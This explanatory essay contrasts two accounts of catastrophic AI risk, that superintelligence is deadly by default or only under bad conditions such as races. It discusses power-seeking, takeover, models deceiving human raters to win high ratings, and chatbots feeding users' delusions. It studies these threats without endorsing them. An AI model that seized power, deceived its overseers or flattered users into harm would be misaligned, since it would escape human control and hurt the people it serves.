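# Dangerous by default or dangerous by circumstance: two accounts of catastrophic risk from advanced AI

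## The two accounts and the ideas behind them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that they would eventually take control. Film-makers then gave the idea more attention than scholars did until the 2010s. In 2023, many senior AI researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

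People who take the risk seriously disagree about where it comes from. Some think a sufficiently capable AI system would be hostile to human interests no matter who built it, unless someone solved a hard problem first. Others think the danger comes mainly from the conditions under which companies and states are building AI, and that better conditions would remove most of it.

The disagreement has become practical. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years. The Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, counts it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September. AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building their successors.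 In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives this as the main reason progress has sped up so sharply since the summer.

### Shared terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program on an ordinary laptop already has this kind of advantage in one area, since it can beat any grandmaster. In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks people to imagine machines having the same advantage over humans in everything.

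*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend, and *misalignment* is the failure to do so. Vold and Harris use a standard textbook's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for the dirt it picks up. It scores the most points by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again, so the carpet never stays clean.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. An asteroid impact like the one that killed off the dinosaurs would qualify, but a pandemic that killed millions would not if societies recovered. Writers often illustrate loss of control with gorillas, which still exist but whose fate now depends more on human decisions than on anything they do themselves.

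### The default account

The *default account* is the view that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, even if developed under good conditions, unless people first solved the hard technical problem of aligning a system so capable that they could no longer check or correct what it does. Holden Karnofsky uses "default" differently on the blog Cold Takes, for a world in which companies race ahead without specific countermeasures.

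MIRI, a nonprofit that has worked on this problem for two decades, argues that developers have little control over what a modern AI system will aim at, because they build it by adjusting a large network until its outputs score well rather than by writing it line by line. The system may behave well throughout its training and still have aims that nobody chose. Training can teach it not to harm people without making it care whether they live. In MIRI's view, a system that far exceeds human ability could be fatal without malice, because it would treat people much as builders treat the crabgrass on a construction site. MIRI expects the same outcome whether a private company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system, so it sees no safety in getting the right people there first. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively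 and soon.

Even the best-known defenders of the default account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, do not believe alignment is impossible, as Steven Adler points out in a review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI expects that safe designs exist in principle, but thinks finding them could take several generations of researchers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defined two theses that are the usual starting point for explaining why a very intelligent system would not simply see that harming people is wrong. Both concern an agent's *final goals*, the things it pursues for their own sake. Here, saying that an AI system has a goal means only that it persistently steers events towards some outcome, whether or not it feels anything.

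The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A brilliant accountant, for example, can use that skill to help a children's hospital or to commit fraud. Bostrom gives the examples of an artificial mind that might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will produce.

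*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Bostrom observes that people with very different ambitions nearly all file tax returns, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost any ambition. Whatever its long-term goal, an AI system would likewise do better at achieving it if the system stayed switched on, kept the goal from being altered and had more resources. *Power-seeking* is the part of this pattern that involves acquiring control over resources, systems or people as a means to something else.

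### The circumstance account

The *circumstance account* holds that catastrophe is likely because of the social and strategic conditions under which AI is being developed, and would be unlikely under better ones. Its proponents point to rivalry between companies and between states, haste, weak rules, and growing dependence on systems that would be disruptive to switch off. A company may know which precautions to take and still skip them because its competitors will not wait. Researchers call this structural risk, meaning danger that arises from the incentives and relations among the actors, even if none of them intends harm or makes a mistake.

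Amodei is a prominent defender of the claim that better conditions would make catastrophe unlikely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster, so it is wrong to picture building AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. No one can bring the risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Amodei is less definite about how likely catastrophe is under current conditions, but the September essay warns that commercial incentives can feed a race to the bottom, and that unchecked progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems they build.

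A *race* here is a competition in which each developer gains by being first and loses time by taking precautions. Two newspapers with the same scoop are in a similar race. If one editor takes an extra day to call a second source, that paper's story may be more accurate, but everyone will already have read the other paper's.

The *safety cost* is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. A delivery firm accepts a similar loss when it fits its vans with speed limiters and makes fewer deliveries a day. Vold and Harris, drawing on later work by Bostrom, describe two forms this cost could take. A developer might have to pause work on a nearly finished system, because some control mechanisms can only be invented or installed at that stage, or the safe version of a system might run more slowly or do less than the unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could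 accept either loss and stay ahead, but in a close race it would probably fall behind a competitor that skipped the precaution.

### One careful team

A hypothetical case shows how much the two accounts differ. Suppose a team sets out to build a superintelligence under nearly ideal conditions. It has no close rivals, its members are competent and well-meaning, its funders are patient, an outside inspector can stop the work, and the team spends several extra years on testing. It uses improved versions of today's methods, and when it starts, nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

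Holders of the default account still expect disaster. The team can only test its system in settings where the system has no real chance of taking over, and MIRI argues that good behaviour there tells the team very little about what the system will do once it has that chance. Similarly, watching a candidate wield power in a board game, under observation, would not show whether the candidate would abuse high office. The first true test comes when the system could actually take over, and failing it would be disastrous. The team's good intentions do not change this, and its extra years help only if they produce a solution. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could tell a real solution from a fatal one.

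People who hold the circumstance account mostly do not expect disaster. The team might still fail, but it does not face the pressures they blame for the danger. If a test turns up something alarming, the team can stop and find out why, because it loses little by stopping. Extra time matters a great deal on this view. Amodei thinks that if developers had even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability, and used them to advance alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong could fall greatly. He argues that researchers can make use of the time because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to show how alignment fails.

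Both camps would want the team to stop if it concluded that it could not build the system safely. MIRI wants no one to build superintelligence before there is a scientific consensus that it will not destroy humanity, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. They disagree about whether a careful team, working with methods like the present ones, could build the system safely or at least discover in time that it had failed. If a competitor were six months behind the team, this disagreement would be hidden, because both camps would then have reason to expect trouble.

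### How the two ideas developed

The default account took shape first. In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. He used "Friendly", with a capital F, as a technical term for such a system. The project was based on the idea that an artificial mind would differ from a human one in ways people tend to overlook, so its builders would have to design benevolence into it.

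Bostrom gave the idea its academic form in the 2012 paper on the two theses and then in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book's chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" combines the theses with the supposition that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. If its goals need not resemble human ones, and if nearly any goal gives it reason to acquire resources without limit, then the outlook is poor for people who need those resources. In one of the book's examples, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. But Bostrom also described how competition might drive rival teams to invest less and less in safety, so both accounts can be traced back to the book.

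Around 2019 several researchers made incentives central to their accounts of AI risk. In February of that year Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third category, structure, to the two that analysts had usually used, accidents and misuse. GovAI's summary of the article explains that some risks fit neither of the original categories, and gives the example that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence. That summer *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly may already be weaker than is ideal, and that competition may weaken them further, until companies acting in their own interests produce a result that none of them wants. In 2021 Vold and Harris contrasted the earliest arguments, about hypothetical advanced systems that escape control, with a newer set that they called more immediate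 and more practically grounded.

The older idea reached a wide public again in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares, its president. AI Frontiers (2025) summarizes their argument as "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it". Their thesis, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds such AI with anything remotely like current techniques. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, placed the book in a line that runs from Bostrom through Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019).

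In 2026 supporters of the two ideas challenged each other's views. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling, and his essays of September and November proposed ways to slow development. When Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky replied that people had named this result in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from Understanding AI, reports the reply and also raises the possibility that such ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. In December the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. Mowshowitz grants that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of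 the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for the systems that come next.

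## What "by default" means and how to tell the accounts apart

People on every side of this dispute predict what advanced AI will do "by default", meaning if nobody intervenes, but writers disagree about what counts as an intervention. The phrase has at least four meanings in the literature, and under some of them a person can believe that AI is dangerous by default and still hold the circumstance account.

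### Four meanings of "by default"

The simplest meaning of "by default" is that nobody takes special action. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts of one of the most common arguments for existential risk, assumes "Inaction", meaning that people make no further special effort to reduce the risk. AI Impacts assumes this because people deciding whether to make such efforts need to know what would happen without them, not because it predicts inaction. A doctor does the same when describing how an illness progresses without treatment. The outlook may be grim even if a cheap drug cures the illness, so showing that inaction leads to disaster does not show that the disaster is hard to prevent.

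Other writers mean that developers carry on with their present methods. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), imagines a company that trains a model on a wide variety of difficult tasks, rewarding it according to human ratings and other measures of performance. Cotra concludes that AI would more likely than not take over if three assumptions hold:

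- Companies push to build the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before a model could defeat humanity.
- The training method keeps working on larger models and harder tasks.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

Of Cotra's three assumptions, one concerns the training method and the other two concern how companies behave. Cotra adopts those two as a starting point for analysis, "not because I believe they are true". A reader who expects companies to pause in time could accept the whole argument and still think a takeover unlikely. Cotra is less hopeful about a pause, but the reason is competition. Cotra expects that someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to race ahead, and that everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first.

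On Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses "by default" to mean both with today's methods and without specific countermeasures.

Optimists also use "by default" to mean that developers continue with present methods. *Alignment will happen by default*, a post from November 2025, argues that models learn what is good and bad from the text they first train on, and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. Its author thinks existing tools will probably be enough but still wants developers to do "all the obvious things for alignment", so this default includes much deliberate work. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* also describes alignment as a disposition that models inherit from human writing. It treats misuse by bad actors as a serious but separate problem, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect a catastrophe.

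"By default" can also mean that most possible goals would lead to disaster, just as most random strings of letters are nonsense. AI Impacts argues that instrumental convergence seems to make it hard to find goals that are both useful and compatible with human survival. An AI that aimed only to increase a company's revenue might be very valuable to the company for a time, then do great harm by gathering resources without regard for ethics. Cotra applies the same idea to the hypothetical model once people lose track of what it is doing.

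This meaning involves no assumption about rivalry or regulation, so it is the closest of the four to the default account. But developers do not choose goals at random. AI Impacts itself raises the objection that human goals already vary, and that an imperfectly trained AI might still have goals well within the human range. A defender who argues from "most possible goals are bad" to "the system will probably have a bad goal" needs a further premise about which goals training tends to produce.

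Lastly, some people use "by default" for what happens when ordinary commercial incentives and rules are left to work. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) describes conversations with five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI. One of them, Rohin Shah, was optimistic mainly because he thought people would probably fix problems as they came up. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in smaller ways before their failures could threaten extinction. Bergal noticed that many of the optimists' arguments were not especially technical. Economists or sociologists might be better able than safety researchers to predict whether researchers will correct a broken system or merely patch it and release it again.

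Others forecast the opposite. *What should AI safety be trying to achieve?*, a report on interviews with safety experts, describes the default for a new technology as one where its developers largely ignore safety. Both forecasts are about institutions and could change if the institutions did. In this last sense of "default", the default is a set of circumstances, so "dangerous by default" restates the circumstance account.

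In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asks whether the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake. People and states have a wide range of motives, with many acting largely from self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them.

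Bostrom's "default" describes the present political order, so a technology that is deadly by default in his sense might do little harm in a better-governed world. He says explicitly that his vulnerable world hypothesis does not mean civilization is doomed. Someone who holds the circumstance account could accept the hypothesis without changing their mind.

### A test

Since the phrase "by default" cannot separate the two accounts, it is better to compare the risk under different conditions. Suppose someone builds a superintelligence. Let *P*(actual) be the probability that an existential catastrophe follows under actual conditions, and let *P*(best) be the probability under the best conditions people could feasibly bring about. On the default account, both probabilities are high. On the circumstance account, *P*(actual) is high and *P*(best) is low. Anyone who thinks both are low rejects both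 accounts.

Both probabilities assume that someone builds the system. Without that assumption, the best conditions would include nobody trying to build it, so *P*(best) would be close to zero and even MIRI would seem to hold the circumstance account.

A lot depends on what is feasible. A world without selfish people might be much safer, but nobody knows how to produce one. Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world, and thinks that two of them, restricting technology and narrowing the range of human motives, offer only limited promise. The other two are extremely effective policing and effective global governance, both of which are also ambitious. Two people could agree on every technical question about AI and still disagree about *P*(best) if only one of them thinks rival states could enforce a treaty.

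Where extra time comes from also matters. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* thought that three years of work on near-human systems, before they became obviously superintelligent, would make a takeover about a third as likely. Those years belong in both probabilities if they come from the natural pace of the technology, since everyone gets them whatever the politics, but only in *P*(best) if they come from an agreement to slow down.

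The test has no fixed threshold for "high", and many people hold views in between. Suppose someone puts *P*(actual) at 60% and *P*(best) at 20%. Better conditions would then remove two-thirds of the danger, but the remaining 20% would still be far more than anyone accepts from a power station or an airliner. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives a wider range, from a 7% risk of takeover under the best of his plans to 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

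The default account attributes catastrophic risk to the difficulty of alignment, so a high *P*(best) would support it only if that difficulty were the cause. *P*(best) could instead be high because even the best feasible institutions could not stop a dictator from using a perfectly obedient superintelligence to seize the world.

### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Philosophers have studied the property this test tries to measure. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal claim *sensitive* if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail if those circumstances differed in various ways, and *insensitive* to the extent that it would survive such changes. If Suzy throws a large rock squarely at a glass bottle, the bottle shatters, and it would also have shattered an hour later or in a light wind. Now suppose Billy has promised to smash the bottle if and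 only if Suzy scratches her nose. She does, and he smashes it. The breakage depends on the scratch, but the scratch would not have led to it if Billy had stayed at home.

Woodward takes the basic idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who compared a point-blank shooting with a letter of recommendation. Only something very remarkable could save the shooting victim. The letter gets one person a job, which sends other applicants to other jobs, where they meet different partners and have different children, who eventually die. Those deaths depend on the letter, as the victim's death depends on the shooting, but any of many small differences would have diverted the chain of events.

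The causal claim in dispute is that building a superintelligence leads to catastrophe. The default account treats this claim as insensitive, like the one about the shot, while the circumstance account treats it as sensitive, because it depends on rivalry as the earlier example depended on Billy's promise. Both accounts agree that without a superintelligence this particular catastrophe would not happen. Woodward distinguishes these two conditionals, and argues that when people judge whether a cause is a normal one, they care more about whether the effect would still follow from the cause than about whether it would still be absent without it.

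*Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* has an example closer to politics. In a deeply racist society that denies education to people with dark skin, having dark skin leads to illiteracy, but it would not in a society that educated everyone. Woodward thinks it can be misleading to say that genes cause a trait when the effect depends heavily on social practices that others impose. Someone who holds the circumstance account can object in the same way to saying that superintelligence causes extinction.

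An insensitive claim can still have exceptions. Woodward's example is the second law of thermodynamics, which can fail in principle but holds for almost every arrangement of the molecules in an ordinary quantity of gas. Similarly, one lucky developer who built a superintelligence and survived would not refute the default account, but its defenders would have to explain a long run of such successes.

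Woodward also gives some guidance on which changes to consider. People tend to set aside changes that seem improbable, or that would alter institutions that are usually stable and hard to change. They also treat adding something to a situation as a bigger departure than taking something away. For example, people don't call Suzy's throw a sensitive cause just because adding a steel barrier would have stopped the rock.

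This creates a difficulty for the circumstance account. Ending a race between companies or states would probably mean adding inspectors, a treaty and some way to punish cheats, even though it is natural to describe the change as removing the race. The reform then looks more like the steel barrier, and a critic can reply that almost any danger is sensitive to a thick enough barrier. Woodward's approach to such disputes is to name the change and ask what would happen under it. Two people may disagree about whether the barrier is far-fetched but still agree that the rock would not get past it. The test likewise works best when the conditions are spelled out, for example that there is no competitor within two years and an inspector has the power to stop the work.

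### Accident, misuse and structure

An older division of AI risks, into accidents and misuse, resembles this one but groups the risks differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse as harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice. They thought these categories drew attention only to the last step in a causal chain, such as an engineer's carelessness or a criminal's act. From a structural perspective, changing one person's behavior would often hardly reduce the risk, although both categories suggest it would reduce it a great deal. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

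Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

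The crash was an accident with a structural cause, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore recommends treating structure as a perspective on any risk. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much incentives affect a given risk.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) goes further. He thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and that talk of accident and misuse hides this. In his view, "accident" suggests an unpredictable event and excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests a villain, but he argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some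 risk of extinction for a large personal benefit. He expects reckless deployment and calls it the default for any unregulated technology that can seriously harm outsiders, which is again the commercial sense of "default".

Several researchers replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone. John Wentworth said he associates it with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated, as in industrial accidents. Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or company did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that other framings lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

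Steven Byrnes defended the distinction on practical grounds. Newcomers tend to assume that an AI catastrophe would have to be intentional, and he needs a way to describe a system that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on. Rob Bensinger was wary of replacing "accident" with a word like "recklessness". He thought researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the warning did not apply to them, and people would argue about the developers' psychology instead of examining the AI's properties.

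Much of this argument is about the connotations of words, and the two sides ended up closer than they first appeared. Krueger objected mainly to using the two terms as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed. Byrnes gave the example of a war in which both countries use advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire. Each system might do what its generals asked, without either country misusing it. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that lawyers have finer categories for blame: intended harm, known side effects, recklessness, negligence and true accidents.

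But we can't tell which account is correct by deciding who is to blame. A reckless company and a conscientious one might build equally deadly systems. An accident could happen to a team working under ideal conditions, as the default account predicts, or it could result, as the Uber crash did, from pressures that a better-run industry would not have had. Structural risks mostly fit the circumstance account, but some incentives may be so entrenched that no feasible reform would change them. *P*(best) would then be high even if alignment were easy.

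One also can't tell the accounts apart by looking for structural elements in a story. Krueger observes that even Yudkowsky's stories of doom include races, and teams that talk themselves into cutting corners. Yudkowsky can include these and still hold the default account because he thinks disaster would follow even without them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend looking further back along the causal chain, but Woodward points out that a chain's length is separate from its sensitivity. A long chain may be less sensitive to background conditions than a short one that depends on a single promise.

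### Three cases

In the first case, a lone builder has the same good conditions as the careful team with no close rivals, and still loses control of the system. Rivalry cannot explain this failure, but one failure does not establish the default account, because the builder may have been unlucky. Bostrom describes a category of technologies whose risk is hidden, so that even well-coordinated people would go ahead and turn out to be wrong. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into strange matter. The default account requires most careful builders to fail. If only one in a hundred did, *P*(best) would be about 1%, and the circumstance account could still be correct.

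If two companies raced to release a better chess program and both skipped their usual tests, customers might get a buggy program, but *P*(actual) and *P*(best) would both be practically zero. Haste and rivalry can cause a catastrophe only if the product can do catastrophic harm, so the circumstance account must also include a claim about the technology.

That claim need not be about misalignment. A technology that seems harmless by itself may be dangerous when rivals fear each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the European railways before the First World War, which on one prominent interpretation helped to bring the war about. The trains worked as their builders intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

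In the third case, alignment takes ten years to solve, but developers have only three because they are racing each other. In the third year, one of them builds a superintelligence without a solution, and it destroys humanity. The default account is true here because the system would have been just as deadly if anyone else had built it, and calling off the race on the day of the launch would not have made it safer. The circumstance account is also true, because nobody waited on account of the race, and a world that could wait ten years would have been safe.

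The comparison of *P*(actual) with *P*(best) does not show this by itself. If states could make an agreement that lasted ten years, *P*(best) would be low. If the best agreement they could manage broke down after six, *P*(best) would still be high, and the extra three years would have achieved nothing. In practice nobody knows in advance how long a solution will take, so extra time raises the chance of having one. If *s* is the chance that someone finds a solution before anyone builds the system, then:

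risk = *s* × (risk with a solution) + (1 − *s*) × (risk without one)

A person can believe both accounts, as an example with invented figures shows. If the risk is 90% without a solution and 5% with one, and rivalry leaves only a 10% chance of finding the solution in time, the total risk is 81.5%. If better conditions raise that chance to 80%, the total falls to 22%. The 90% represents the default account's claim about a system built too early, and the fall from 81.5% to 22% represents the circumstance account's claim about better conditions. Someone who doubts that even ten quiet years would produce a solution will expect a much smaller fall.

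Bostrom describes a similar dilemma in an altered version of the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea, but calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom supposes instead that the calculations had left a 1% chance of destroying all life on Earth, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not stop for a 1% risk. They might have gone ahead to keep Nazi Germany from being the only nuclear power. If the test had then ignited the atmosphere, Bostrom would blame the rivalry with Germany as well as bad luck, because the leaders might well have waited if they could have counted on Germany to do the same.

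## The argument that superintelligence is hostile by default

People who hold the default account expect a superintelligence built with present methods to be deadly even if its builders faced no pressure from rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said the argument starts from the idea that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review it as one of two influential arguments that AI could be catastrophic.

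Written out, it has five premises:

1. A superintelligence will pursue goals.
2. Training will not reliably give it the goals its developers intended.
3. Most unintended goals would give it reason to take power from humans.
4. If it tried to take that power, it would succeed.
5. The result would be an existential catastrophe.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar argument, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses as the standard statement. Carlsmith adds that it will become possible and affordable to build such systems, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares can leave out these premises because they claim only what would happen if someone built one.

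Someone can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the five premises were 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 59% likely. For the conclusion to be 90% likely, each premise would have to be about 98% likely.

### Pursuing goals

In *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI capable of sufficiently impressive work will tend to behave as though it wants things, foreseeing obstacles and adapting to them. MIRI's reason is that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. For example, an AI that runs a clinical trial has to notice when a supplier drops out and find another one, and a system that can do this is already pursuing a goal.

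Customers will also pay for systems that choose their own steps. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) compares using one to taking a car to a mechanic. It is easier to tell the mechanic about an odd noise than to diagnose the fault and give step-by-step orders. But such a system may choose steps that its owner would have forbidden.

In Carlsmith's more precise account, the AI would have to compare plans before acting on them, stick to a plan long enough to finish it, and understand the world well enough to consider plans that involve seizing power. It would also have to care at least a little about results in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, gains little by breaking into other people's computers.

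Carlsmith expects developers to give AI systems most of these features on purpose, because a system without them would make a poor employee. He is less sure about long time horizons. He sees no strong commercial case for an AI that plans over unlimited time, although some customers will want an AI that can grow a company over five years or manage a retirement fund. Developers could also create a long horizon by accident, for instance by teaching an AI to minimise harm without noticing that the AI counts harm in the distant future. But Carlsmith thinks people could get a lot of useful work from systems that lack these features, so this premise is more likely to hold for the most ambitious AI systems than for useful AI in general.

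### What training selects

Developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. They give it a task and score its output. An algorithm called gradient descent then nudges each number in the direction that would have raised the score, and the developers repeat this an enormous number of times. Because the score depends only on the output, two networks that responded identically to every training task would score the same, even if one aimed to help the user and the other aimed to get high ratings.

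Many different goals therefore fit the same training record. Suppose people have given a model high ratings for cheerful, useful answers. The model may aim to help them, to keep users satisfied, to sound upbeat or to play the role of a helpful assistant well. All these aims lead to much the same answers as long as ordinary people ask ordinary questions. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* likewise says that many different goals are consistent with the same behaviour. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the model's real aim is a mixture too peculiar for anyone to identify today.

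The aims lead to different behavior when the situation changes. Someone who is losing touch with reality may be most satisfied by a chatbot that agrees with their delusion. A model that aims at satisfaction will then feed the delusion, while one that aims at the person's wellbeing will not. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers produced the same effect in a simple game. They trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which in a sense trained humans to pass on their genes. Human desires served that purpose well in prehistoric conditions, but birth control now lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children.

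Training sometimes favours the unintended goal. Karnofsky points out on Cold Takes that the people who rate a model's answers are often misinformed or confused. They will sometimes mark down a true answer they believe is false, and reward a model that has deceived them into thinking it did well. In those cases, a model that aimed at high ratings would outscore an honest one.

The orthogonality thesis is meant to show that a superintelligence could understand what its developers meant and still not do it. In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who desperately needs to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person will work out how to make cubes efficiently and will keep going even though cubes are boring. Another mind, with no family to feed, could do the same calculations and act on them directly. It could get full marks in an ethics exam and still spend all its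 time making cubes. Like Bostrom's version of the thesis, this shows only that such a mind is possible.

Thorstad accepts that training will leave some errors in an AI's goals, but doubts that they will be large enough to make it disempower people. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. The argument requires an AI that cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or that values something else so much that their losses hardly matter to it. He finds no known case of a misdirected goal that comes close to this, and many of the known cases involve very simple systems. He expects fewer surprises from systems trained on a much wider range of situations.

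Thorstad also tested a well-known example of Stuart Russell's, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He proposed the plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

Yudkowsky and Soares would not find this reassuring. A model trained on the internet can predict which answer people will approve of, and its developers have trained it to give that answer. Yudkowsky and Soares point to chatbots that encouraged users' delusions while calling such behaviour harmful when asked. Thorstad's exchange is good evidence against the older worry that a machine would take its instructions too literally because it did not understand human values. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it could carry out such a plan and expected to gain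 by it.

### Counting goals

An AI might end up with a good goal even if many goals fit its training record. Some defenders of the argument say this is unlikely because most possible goals would be disastrous for people. MIRI therefore holds that not knowing what a superintelligence will want is no reason to think good and bad outcomes are equally likely. Similarly, someone who doesn't know a safe's combination shouldn't expect an even chance of opening it on the first try.

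Developers do not pick an AI's goals at random, but defenders of the argument can count only the goals that fit the training. Yudkowsky and Soares do this when they write that most goals related to playing a friendly role would not have survivable results if an AI pursued them hard enough.

The count still says nothing about which of these goals training tends to produce. Suppose *w*(*g*) is the probability that training produces goal *g*. Then:

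*P*(safe goal) = the sum of *w*(*g*) over all the safe goals that fit the training record

To count goals is to assume that *w* is the same for all of them. On that assumption, if a thousand goals fit and ten are safe, the chance of a safe one is 1%. But if training were a thousand times as likely to produce any given safe goal as any given unsafe one, the chance would be 91%.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an objection of this kind in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, arguing that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary neural networks. For any set of training examples, vastly more functions fit the examples and produce nonsense elsewhere than fit them and also work on new cases. Someone who counted functions would therefore predict that networks memorise their examples and fail at everything else. Networks usually handle new cases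 well, so training must strongly favour some functions over others.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's parameters instead of the functions those settings produce. Training searches through settings, and many more of them produce a simple pattern than a complicated one, so counting them correctly predicts that networks will generalise. Defenders of the counting argument can keep it in this form, but they then have to show that the intended goal is not much simpler than the dangerous ones, which is harder than pointing out that most goals are bad.

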